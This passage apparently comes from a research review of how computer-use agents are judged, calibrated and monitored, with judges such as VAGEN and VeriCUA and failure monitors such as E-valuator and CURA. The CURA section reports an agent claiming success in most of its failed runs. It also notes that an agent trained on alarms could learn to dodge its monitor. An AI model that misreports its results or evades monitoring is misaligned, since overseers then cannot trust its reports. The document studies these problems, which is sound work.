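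The annotators changed 34 verdicts, 33 of them towards the verifier's. Some of these changes were clearly improvements. One annotator had accepted a search for the cheapest used Porsche because the agent had set all the right filters, then learned from the verifier that a cheaper car was visible in the results. In other cases, the annotators may have deferred to the verifier because its explanation was detailed and confident. Having a third person settle each disagreement without knowing who gave which verdict could help distinguish corrections from deference.

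Human labels also depend on what people count as success. An expert on the same team rechecked 30 runs that annotators of another benchmark, AgentRewardBench, had marked as successful, and rejected eight.

### What screenshots leave out

The web shop's green "saved" message can be wrong, and a text editor can show the right words when the file on disk doesn't contain them. No judge can detect such failures from screenshots alone. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the judge inspect the system directly.

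The judge VAGEN starts with the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions. The summary omits the agent's plans, because a weak agent's reasoning often contains false claims. If this evidence isn't enough, VAGEN opens earlier screenshots. It acts in the environment only if those aren't enough either, by running shell commands or Python code or by operating the interface. For instance, it can check whether an agent bought a book by opening the order page, which takes far fewer steps than buying the book.

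Cui and colleagues tested VAGEN on 361 OSWorld tasks, using runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the much weaker UI-TARS-1.5-7B. All the judges used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table gives the accuracy of their verdicts, measured against OSWorld's checking scripts and against human labels. *ProRe* (2025) is an earlier judge that also inspects the environment but relies less on the recorded run.

| Judge | Evidence | Claude runs: scripts | Claude runs: people | UI-TARS runs: scripts | UI-TARS runs: people |
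|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigiRL | Final screenshot | 70.2% | 73.8% | 72.9% | 79.8% |
| ZeroGUI | Last 15 screenshots | 77.2% | 83.7% | 78.9% | 86.7% |
| ProRe | Live environment | 80.2% | 87.3% | 81.2% | 88.4% |
| VAGEN | Recorded run, then live environment | 83.1% | 92.9% | 85.0% | 93.4% |

Accuracy can make a judge look better than it is when the agent usually fails. The scripts marked only 22.4% of UI-TARS's runs as successful, so a judge that rejected every run would agree with them 77.6% of the time, more often than DigiRL did. VAGEN agreed with them 85.0% of the time. Without access to the environment, its accuracy fell to 79.2% on those runs, and from 83.1% to 78.5% on Claude's. Operating the interface helped VAGEN more than running commands or code.

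Every judge agrees more with human labels than with the scripts, because the scripts reject some valid solutions. The published precision, recall and accuracy figures imply that people accepted about 66% of Claude's runs, compared with 55.9% for the scripts, and about 29% of UI-TARS's, compared with 22.4%. Claude's stated confidence would therefore appear about ten points more overconfident when measured against the scripts than against the human labels. The human labels may also contain errors, though, if the annotators looked only at the screen.

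Agents seem to improve more when trained on better verdicts. Training UI-TARS on about 6,000 synthetic tasks with VAGEN's verdicts as the reward raised its success rate on OSWorld from 22.4% to 34.3%, compared with 30.5% when ProRe supplied the rewards. The gap between the two results is about 14 tasks, so some of it could be chance.

VAGEN also attaches a confidence of low, medium or high to each verdict. When several attempts at a task all appear successful, Cui and colleagues use this confidence to choose between them. Their accuracy figures pool the three levels, so they don't show whether a "high" verdict is right more often than a "low" one.

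### Deciding when to look

Two papers from October 2026 each present a judge called VeriCUA that inspects the environment, and they treat doubt in opposite ways. In *VeriCUA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) train the judge to decide what to check and when to stop. If a task requires notes on every slide of a presentation, one slide without notes is enough to reject the run, but GPT-5.4 without this training called for a comparison of all the slides and never reached a verdict. Only the judge is trained. It writes the checks, and a separate model, the probe, carries them out.

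GRPO normally compares several attempts at the same problem. It can't do so here because probing can change the state the agent left behind, and replaying the agent may not reproduce that state. The judge therefore gets one attempt at each finished run, and training compares rewards across different runs. Skipping the probe raises the reward for a correct verdict and increases the penalty for a wrong one. An unresolved verdict receives the lowest reward.

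The table shows how often verdicts agreed with the benchmarks' own checks. Training used only OSWorld, and the other two benchmarks supplied 100 runs each.

| Judge | OSWorld | MobileWorld | WebArena-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with examples in its prompt | 81.4% | 66.3% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, untrained | 73.7% | 73.5% | 61.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, trained | 82.0% | 77.5% | 62.8% |
| MiniCPM-V-4.6 (1B), untrained | 52.3% | 58.8% | 40.5% |
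| MiniCPM-V-4.6 (1B), trained | 77.1% | 75.5% | 62.3% |

After training, a judge with 4 billion parameters matched GPT-5.4 on OSWorld and did better on phone tasks, but training improved it little on WebArena-Verified. An unresolved verdict counts as wrong in these figures, which may explain why the untrained 1B model scored below 50% on a yes-or-no question. Part of the benefit of training may be that the judge learned to give a definite verdict. Wang and colleagues kept only runs whose outcome stayed the same in six replays, so the test leaves out unstable cases that a judge would meet in practice.

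They then used the judge's verdicts to train an agent, which had four attempts at each of 280 tasks. It solved 132 of them at least once, a small improvement over 123 before training and 128 after training with the untrained judge. The trained judge used the probe only 4.3% of the time here, so it based nearly all its verdicts on the recorded run. Its verdicts disagreed with the benchmark 18.6% of the time, but it rarely missed a success (4.6%), so most of its errors were probably failures that it accepted.

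### Letting the judge abstain

*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that can abstain. The judge explores the application before writing the requirements, so that it knows, for example, where a notes program stores its files. It then reads screens, files and databases, and marks each requirement as met, unmet or unknown. The agent's own report that it has finished can suggest where to look, but only an observation, such as reading the saved file, can prove that a requirement is met. When the judge has access to the machine, it can confirm a requirement with one reading of stored data but needs two separate checks to reject one. It abstains if an essential requirement stays unknown and none is unmet.

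The table compares it with a model that judges the recorded run in one call and with a checking script written by a model. All three used the same Gemini model. ScienceBoard is a set of tasks in scientific software.

| Benchmark | Measure | One-call judge | Generated script | VeriCUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | Accuracy | 78.4% | 82.4% | 90.5% |
| | False positives | 15.4% | 16.9% | 7.7% |
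| OSWorld | Accuracy | 73.4% | 75.9% | 79.5% |
| | False positives | 27.9% | 25.9% | 13.9% |
| ScienceBoard | Accuracy | 71.6% | 76.9% | 86.4% |
| | False positives | 24.8% | 21.7% | 5.4% |

VeriCUA decided 82%, 78% and 70% of the runs on the three benchmarks, and the table counts every abstention as a verdict of failure, which helps its score. On OSWorld, it gave correct verdicts on about 69% of all runs, and abstentions on failed runs added another ten points to its accuracy. Leaving out the abstentions raises its false-positive rate there from 13.9% to about 17%, still well below the other two judges' rates. When it gave a verdict, it was right 88.7% of the time, but the other judges might also do better if they could skip their hardest 22% of runs.

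Counting abstentions as failures is a cautious way to select runs for training. Using the same labels for calibration would make the agent look more overconfident than it is, because about half of the OSWorld runs on which VeriCUA abstained had succeeded. Having people label those runs would be safer.

Sun and colleagues also examined recorded runs where VeriCUA's verdict contradicted the reference label. Another model, shown the verdicts without their sources, chose VeriCUA's on 63% of these runs. A model's judgment is weak evidence, but this result is consistent with the faults that people have found in OSWorld's scripts.

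### How a judge's errors distort calibration

Suppose the web-shop agent makes 100 runs, gives each a confidence of 0.8, and succeeds in 50. Its true ECE is 0.30. A judge that recognizes every success but also accepts 20% of the failures counts 60 successes, so the measured ECE falls to 0.20. The agent looks less overconfident than it is because the judge counts 10 failed runs as successes.

A real judge also misses successes. If p is the true success rate, f the false-positive rate and m the miss rate, the judge accepts a share

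J = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f = f + (1 − m − f)p

The next table applies the error rates from the Browserbase runs to the 100 shop runs.

| Labels from | Successes counted | Measured ECE |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's database | 50 | 0.30 |
| WebVoyager with GPT-4o | 74 | 0.06 |
| Universal Verifier | 38.5 | 0.415 |

With WebVoyager's labels, the badly overconfident agent appears almost perfectly calibrated. With the Universal Verifier's labels, it appears more overconfident than it is, because the Universal Verifier rarely accepts failures but misses 31% of successes, and so undercounts successes. A low false-positive rate is therefore not enough to make a judge suitable for measuring calibration.

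Random errors by the judge also lower the measured AUROC of an agent whose confidence ranks its runs well. Suppose the agent instead gave every success a higher confidence than every failure, for a true AUROC of 1. If the judge's errors were unrelated to the agent's confidence, both among successes and among failures, the measured AUROC would be 0.68 with WebVoyager's labels and 0.82 with the Universal Verifier's.

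An agent trained on such labels would learn the distortion. Under a Brier reward, it would do best to state J, the chance that the judge will accept the run, instead of p. With WebVoyager's error rates, that means stating 0.60 for a run it knew had failed and 0.88 for one it knew had succeeded.

If the error rates are known, a researcher can solve the formula for the true success rate:

p = (J − f) / (1 − m − f)

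For WebVoyager, this gives (0.74 − 0.60) / 0.28 = 0.50, as it should. When Rosset and colleagues rescored Fara-7B's runs on the WebVoyager benchmark with their own verifier, its measured success rate fell from 74.6%, the figure from the benchmark's judge, to 37.9%. If their verifier made errors there at the same rates as on the Browserbase runs, the correction would put the true rate at about 49%.

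Dividing by a small number also magnifies chance variation. With correct labels, 100 runs would give the success rate to within about 10 percentage points either way. Even if f and m were known exactly, the corrected rate would be uncertain by about 16 points with the Universal Verifier and 31 with WebVoyager. They aren't known exactly, because the Browserbase set has only about 18 successes for estimating the miss rate.

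The formula also assumes that the judge's error rate is the same whatever the agent's confidence, which fails when the same evidence misleads both. Suppose the agent states 0.9 whenever the green "saved" message appears and 0.4 otherwise, and the judge accepts exactly the runs in which it sees that message. The agent's AUROC against the judge's verdicts is then 1, even if the message has nothing to do with whether the new address reached the database. The judge's overall error rates can't correct for this, so someone has to check the database itself for at least a sample of runs at each confidence level.

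## When should an uncertain agent stop or ask?

A confidence estimate does nothing for a run in progress until a rule turns it into an action, such as stopping, asking the user or reconsidering the next step. C. K. Chow derived the classic rule in 1970, for a classifier that may decline to answer. A right answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1, and declining costs λ. If the best answer has a chance p of being right, giving it costs 1 − p on average, so the classifier should answer only when

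p ≥ 1 − λ

With λ = 0.2, the agent answers when p, its stated chance of being right, is at least 0.8. This cut-off depends only on the penalties, so a better model has the same cut-off but reaches it more often. The rule also assumes that p is accurate. An agent that states 0.9 when its true chance is 0.6 would answer when it should decline.

Lin and colleagues give the obvious rule for agents, which is to continue while the run's estimated chance of success is at least 1 − λ and to stop otherwise. This rule assumes that all mistakes are equally bad and that stopping is equally bad at every step, but neither assumption holds for most runs.

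### Equal risk, unequal harm

Suppose an agent is 90% sure that it is about to open the right file, and later 90% sure that it is about to email the right person. The risk is the same, but the agent can close a wrong file and can't take back an email. Lin and colleagues, who use this pair of examples, therefore distinguish the risk of failure from the value of intervening:

A = E[U | intervene, history] − E[U | continue, history]

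Here U is utility, the value of the final outcome minus all costs, including that of the intervention. Intervening is worthwhile when A is above zero.

Suppose completing either task is worth 10 points, and asking the user a question subtracts 1 point and always gets the right answer. Opening the wrong file subtracts 0.2 points for the time lost before the agent finds the right one. If the agent emails the wrong person, the outcome is worth −20 points.

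| Next action | Continue | Ask first | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the file | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 9.8 = 9.98 | 9 | −0.98 |
| Send the email | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 | 9 | +2 |

With these numbers, the agent should ask about the email unless it is at least 97% sure, but it should not ask about the file however unsure it is, so a single confidence threshold cannot work for both.

Whether to intervene also depends on how much the intervention would help. Suppose success is worth ten points and a hint deducts one. If the hint would raise a run's chance of success from 10% to 15%, it would add only half a point to the expected score before the deduction. An alarm on this run would be correct, since it will probably fail, but the only reason to act on the alarm would be to save computation. Similarly, in research on learning to defer, a system should hand a case to an expert when its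 own expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the penalty for asking. These aren't always the cases where the system is most uncertain. For example, an agent may not know which order a customer meant, but asking her won't help much if she has forgotten.

When the agent asks also matters. In the web shop, asking which order to change is most useful before the agent overwrites an address, and nearly useless once the parcel has left. But waiting can make the question unnecessary, because the next page may show that only one order is still on its way. Lin and colleagues describe this as an optimal-stopping problem, in which the agent weighs the evidence it could still gather against the options it could lose.

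A is harder to estimate than the risk of failure, because any one run shows what happened with the intervention or without it, never both. Researchers can still compare averages over many runs. Let p be the success rate without interventions, r the share of failures that interventions rescue, and d the share of successes that they spoil. The success rate then changes by

(1 − p) r − p d

Interrupting an agent that succeeds 80% of the time helps only if the rate at which interruptions rescue failing runs is more than four times the rate at which they spoil successful ones. For an agent that succeeds 20% of the time, the rescue rate only has to exceed a quarter of the spoiling rate. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) found this pattern when a language-model critic interrupted runs that it expected to fail. The interruptions made agents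 that usually succeed worse, in some cases drastically, and improved agents that usually fail by only 1 to 3 percentage points. A small pilot estimated both rates and correctly predicted which agents would benefit. These rates mattered more than how accurately the critic predicted failure.

### Thinking again when confidence is low

The least disruptive intervention is to make the agent reconsider before it acts, without involving the user. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) does this without any training. At each step, the agent writes an action, a confidence from 0 to 1 and a short explanation of its doubts. All three stay in its memory, so an early doubt can make later steps more cautious.

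If the confidence is below a threshold (0.85 by default), the agent doesn't carry out the action. It gets its own explanation back, with an instruction to address the concerns in it, and samples three new proposals, each of which it can revise up to three times. An action's score is the sum of the confidences of the samples that proposed it, divided by three. If two samples propose opening a drawer, with confidences of 0.7 and 0.8, and one proposes going to the desk, with 0.95, opening the drawer wins by 0.50 to 0.32. If the winning score is still below the threshold and the agent normally sees only its last five steps, it loads the whole history and reflects again.

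The researchers tested the method on 140 ALFWorld games and 140 WebShop tasks. The table compares it with a plain agent and with an agent that samples six proposals at every step and takes a majority vote. The ECE, Brier score and AUROC use the confidence stated at the last step.

| Tasks | Method | Success rate | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Plain agent | 63.6% | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.91 |
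| | Majority vote | 69.5% | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.95 |
| | Memory only | 65.7% | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.96 |
| | Reflection only | 72.9% | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.96 |
| | Memory and reflection | 74.3% | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.97 |
| WebShop | Plain agent | 29.3% | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.86 |
| | Majority vote | 37.1% | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| | Memory only | 31.4% | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| | Reflection only | 38.6% | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.87 |
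| | Memory and reflection | 42.9% | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.89 |

Reflection accounts for most of the extra successes, while memory mainly improves calibration. On ALFWorld, memory alone cut ECE by 0.20 while raising the success rate by only 0.02, so the agent must have stated more realistic confidences. The high AUROC values are less impressive than they look because an ALFWorld game ends when the agent finishes the chore, so an agent still searching at the 50-step limit has an obvious reason for low confidence. Scoring each run by its lowest confidence instead gave AUROCs of 0.67 for the plain agent and 0.79 for the full method.

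Zhang and colleagues' method rescued 20 of the plain agent's 51 failures (39%) and turned 5 of its 89 successes into failures (6%). They report these rates as 14.3% and 3.6%, but their breakdown shows that those percentages are shares of all 140 games, so the result is better than they claim. A split of 20 to 5 would rarely arise by chance. The method beat majority voting by about seven games on ALFWorld and eight tasks on WebShop, so that advantage is less certain. Some of the gain over the plain agent may come from sampling several proposals, which the voting agent also does.

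A needless reflection can spoil a run that would have succeeded. In one game the agent had correctly found a pen on a desk, but its confidence fell slightly below the threshold, which triggered a reflection. The agent began to wonder whether the pen was a pencil, left to search a drawer and ran out of steps. Higher confidence after a reflection is also weak evidence that the reflection fixed anything. In a separate test of thresholds, more than nine in ten reflections increased the stated confidence, and in the examples the researchers plotted, the increase was often larger in runs that went on to fail.

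That test also casts doubt on whether the agent reflects only when it needs to. With the full history in view, it reflected on 77% of steps at the recommended threshold of 0.90, compared with 36% at 0.85. So about four in ten steps had a confidence between the two values, probably because the model often wrote exactly 0.85. The success rate was 92.1% at 0.90 and 87.9% at 0.85, a difference of six games. The paper reports 2,097 model calls for 2,717 steps at the higher threshold, but every step needs at least one call, so this can't be the total. It matches the number of reflections. With three samples per reflection, the total would be at least 9,000 calls, compared with about 5,800 at 0.85.

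A fixed threshold is also the same for a search as for a purchase. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future work adapt the threshold to the stakes. Under their rule, high-stakes actions need a higher threshold because it triggers more reflections, although they describe the cautious setting as a lower one.

### Showing less and asking the user

An agent can't learn what the user wants by reflecting. RecAgent, the phone agent Hao, Wang and Zhou (2025) built in *Uncertainty-Aware GUI Agent*, asks the user when an ambiguous request leaves several reasonable choices. If the difficulty is finding the right element on a crowded screen, it instead reduces the number of elements it considers.

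To narrow down the elements on the screen, the agent first writes a subgoal, such as "open a shopping app". Three filters then pick elements that fit the subgoal, one by matching keywords, one by comparing meanings and one by asking a language model. The agent chooses from everything that at least one filter picked. In one example, this cut the list from 47 elements to 5. If the chosen action doesn't work, the agent goes back to the previous screen, removes that element from the list and tries another.

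With GPT-4o, RecAgent completed 47.8% of the AndroidWorld tasks, compared with 40.5% for M3A, the agent it builds on. The filters alone gave 43.5% and the retries alone 42.1%, so the two seem to work better together, although each step between these scores is only a few of the 116 tasks. Filtering can also hurt, because an agent can't succeed if the filter drops the right element. On 62 crowded screens where the agent had to perform a single action, it succeeded 64.5% of the time with no filter, 53.2% with keyword filtering alone and 69.3% with all three filters.

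These results don't test the part of RecAgent that asks questions, because Hao and colleagues switched it off for all the benchmarks. They illustrate it with a coffee order, in which the agent reaches a page of sweetness options and asks which one the user wants, but they didn't count needless questions. A prompted model decides whether to ask by answering yes or no. The decision doesn't use a confidence estimate, so a developer can't check its calibration or adjust how often the agent asks.

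RecAgent's design also depends heavily on actions being reversible. The model considers whether to ask the user only after each successful action, when it can see the resulting screen. That works in the coffee example because opening the options page doesn't commit the user to anything. If the action were "Place order", the question would come too late. Retries have the same limitation, since an agent can leave a page it opened by mistake but can't take back a message it sent.

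### An alarm with a bounded false-alarm rate

Any rule that an agent or monitor applies at every step has many chances to interrupt a good run. If a check wrongly flags 5% of good runs at each step, independently, it will flag 64% of them at least once in 20 steps. Calibrating the scores doesn't prevent this, because calibration doesn't limit the share of successful runs that get a bad score on at least one step (the false-alarm rate).

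*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) turns the scores of any verifier into an alarm with a limit on the rate of false alarms. The verifier, which can be a prompted model, scores the run after each step. The method tests the hypothesis that the run will succeed, and raises an alarm when the scores so far give strong enough evidence against it. It needs past runs with known outcomes, which it splits into two sets.

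With one set, it learns to measure the evidence. The ideal measure at step t is the ratio

Mₜ = p₀(S₁, …, Sₜ) / p₁(S₁, …, Sₜ)

where S₁ to Sₜ are the scores so far, and p₀ and p₁ are their probability densities among failed and successful runs. A ratio of 4 means that a failed run is four times as likely as a successful one to produce such a sequence. Nobody knows these densities, but a simple classifier for each step can estimate the chance g that a run with these scores will succeed. If π is the overall success rate, then by Bayes' rule

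Mₜ ≈ [(1 − g) / g] × [π / (1 − π)]

With π = 0.5 and g = 0.2, the ratio is 4. With π = 0.8 and the same g, the ratio is 16, because the scores had to move the estimate much further from its starting value.

The method uses the other set to choose the threshold. It records the highest ratio that each successful run in that set reached, because a run sets off an alarm if its ratio ever crosses the threshold. Suppose the set has 100 successful runs, and the user wants at most 10% false alarms and accepts a 5% chance of exceeding that rate. The method sorts the 100 maxima and uses the 96th smallest as the threshold. This would be too low only if at least 96 of the maxima fell below the level that 90% of successful runs stay under, and the chance of that is about 2.4%. With the 95th smallest, the chance would be 5.8%, which is above the limit.

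The guarantee is therefore that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of past runs, the false-alarm rate is at most α. The example uses α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, which require at least 29 successful runs. With fewer, the method never raises an alarm.

If the true ratio were available, setting the threshold would require no data. Over successful runs, the true ratio starts at 1 and does not rise on average, so by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With an estimated ratio, the chance can exceed this limit, as the comparison on HotpotQA shows. The table uses a limit of 40%.

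| Method | Failed runs flagged | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's score with a fixed cut-off | 84% | 60% |
| Estimated ratio, threshold from Ville's inequality | 84% | 41% |
| Verifier's score, threshold from past runs | 36% | 12% |
| E-valuator | 78% | 31% |

E-valuator stayed within every limit on all six mathematics and question-answering datasets tested. The comparison with the third row somewhat overstates the benefit of the ratio, because that method used far less of its false-alarm allowance. Its scores came from asking a model for a probability, and if many runs get the same round number, a threshold can't be set finely.

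Sadhuka and colleagues also measured how many tokens an agent saves by stopping at the alarm. On the MATH problems, the agent got 49% right with 84% of the tokens, compared with 57% when it always finished. This is little better than skipping 14% of the problems at random, which would also have lost about 14% of the right answers and saved about 14% of the tokens. In the best case, the agent kept 90% of its accuracy with 80% of the tokens.

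The guarantee covers only false alarms, so an alarm that never goes off would satisfy it. It holds only if future successful runs resemble past ones, with the same agent, verifier and mix of tasks.

### Failures that end with a success claim

The methods so far rely on what an agent or a verifier writes about the run. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent's own report can give a user almost no information about whether a run succeeded. Its agent, built on qwen3.7-plus, fully solved 290 of 361 OSWorld tasks. The agent claimed success in 64 of its 71 failures, and 61 of those claims mentioned no obstacle. Six other failed runs reached the step limit, and the model provider's content filter stopped the last one. The agent could declare a task failed, but it never did in about 9,100 calls. It claimed success in 92% of the runs that succeeded and 90% of those that failed.

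The agent's working notes were more revealing. In one failed run it wrote "Wait, I've been going in circles" and later reported that it was done. Phrases that signal a change of approach appeared in 83% of failed runs and 45% of successful ones, though failed runs were also 2.4 times as long.

CURA is a monitor that reads what the software around the agent can record, and leaves the agent unchanged. At each step it combines six signals:

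- how often such phrases have appeared recently
- how unusual the step's length, timing and effect on the screen are compared with successful runs
- how far the next screen differs from what a model of successful runs predicts
- the number of tokens written
- how the run spreads its time over different screens
- how new the current screen is

After putting them on a common scale, CURA adds them into a step score Sₜ, which is higher when the run looks worse. It then keeps a running total:

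Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Sₜ − 0.5)

This method, called CUSUM, dates from 1954. A single odd step soon fades from the total, while a series of bad steps adds up. With the threshold of 16.97 that *CURA* uses for a 10% limit on false alarms, nine steps in a row with a score of 2.5 set off the alarm. To choose a threshold, *CURA* tests candidates on held-out successful runs, starting with the strictest and stopping at the first that might exceed the limit. Testing in this fixed order preserves the 95% assurance, which *SafeGround* did not preserve when it tried hundreds of cut-offs.

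The table shows the results for the 361 recorded runs. The last column follows from the counts.

| Limit on false alarms | Successful runs flagged | Failed runs flagged | Median steps left at alarm | Share of alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7 (2.4%) | 20 (28.2%) | 42 | 26% |
| 10% | 19 (6.6%) | 30 (42.3%) | 31 | 39% |
| 20% | 46 (15.9%) | 43 (60.6%) | 19 | 52% |

On successful runs held out from calibration, the false-alarm rate exceeded the limit in 2% to 6.5% of 200 random splits, close to the 5% that the method allows. Detection was three to five points lower in this stricter test. At the 10% limit, CURA caught 41% of failures and an alarm that only counts steps or tokens caught 34%, a difference of about five failures. At the 5% limit, the token counter caught slightly more than CURA, 27% against 24%. After a run has finished, CURA's combined score is not significantly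 better than the total token count either (AUROC 0.83 against 0.80).

Many of the failures CURA detects are ones in which the agent struggles for a long time. It caught 61% of failures on tasks that involve several applications, 22% in the browser and none in the document editor or media player, where failed runs tended to end quickly and without visible trouble. It also can't detect when an agent's belief is wrong. In one document task, the agent carried out its plan without irregularity, but the plan assumed the wrong styles.

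The certificate applies only to one agent and its usual mix of tasks. When Kumar and colleagues gave the agent a stronger planner and kept the old threshold, the false-alarm rate tripled. Recalibrating requires only successful runs, which helps when failures are rare. The researchers also advise against training an agent on its monitor's alarms, because the agent could learn to avoid telltale phrases and keep its runs short.

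An agent's risk of failure can be partly measured before it changes anything. The agent begins each task with a read-only check of whether the task is possible, and the records of that check alone predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.69. Based on the check, the agent also refused 20 of the 27 impossible tasks and none of the possible ones, and refusing at that point can't leave a half-finished change behind.

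### What to do with an alarm

Stopping every flagged run ends some runs that would have succeeded. With a threshold tuned to flag 10% of successful runs, stopping at the alarm saved 28% of the agent's output tokens but lowered the share of solved tasks from 80.3% to 72.3%. Getting outside help instead can avoid most of that loss. In another test, an alarm called in Claude Opus 5 at most twice, and each time it read the recent steps and either gave a short correction or ordered a new plan. With this help, the agent solved 23 of 70 tasks it had failed before, and the alarm called in the stronger model on 38 of the 70. The agent also failed 8 of the 46 flagged tasks it had solved before. The net gain of 15 tasks would raise the success rate to 84.5%.

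That figure is probably too high. The researchers reran all 70 failures, but only the flagged successes. OSWorld agents often fail a task once and solve it the next time, so some of the 23 would have succeeded without help, and Kumar and colleagues say that chance could account for 13. Some of the 244 successes that weren't rerun might also have failed on a second try. Running the supervised agent from scratch on every task would give a fair comparison.

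The counts in CURA's table also give a way to choose the limit. Suppose a person checks every alarm, where c is the effort of one check and g is the benefit of catching a failure early, in the same units. At the 10% limit, 30 of the 49 alarms catch a failure, so checking them is worthwhile if g is more than 1.6 times c. Moving to the 20% limit adds 40 alarms and catches 13 more failures, which is worthwhile only if g is more than 3.1 times c. The benefit could easily be that large if the failure is a wrong email, but it isn't for a wrong file.

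As agents improve, a larger share of their alarms will be false. If an agent succeeded in 95% of runs and the alarm kept the same error rates at the 10% limit, three-quarters of its alarms would interrupt runs that were going well. People who see mostly false alarms may stop reading them, but none of these studies measured how users respond to repeated interruptions.

E-valuator and CURA also apply the same threshold throughout a run, whether the agent is about to open a file or send an email. A developer could add a list of actions that the agent can't undo to either method, and use a much lower threshold for suspicion before each of them. The new threshold would need its own calibration, because checking only at those steps changes how often a successful run sets off the alarm.
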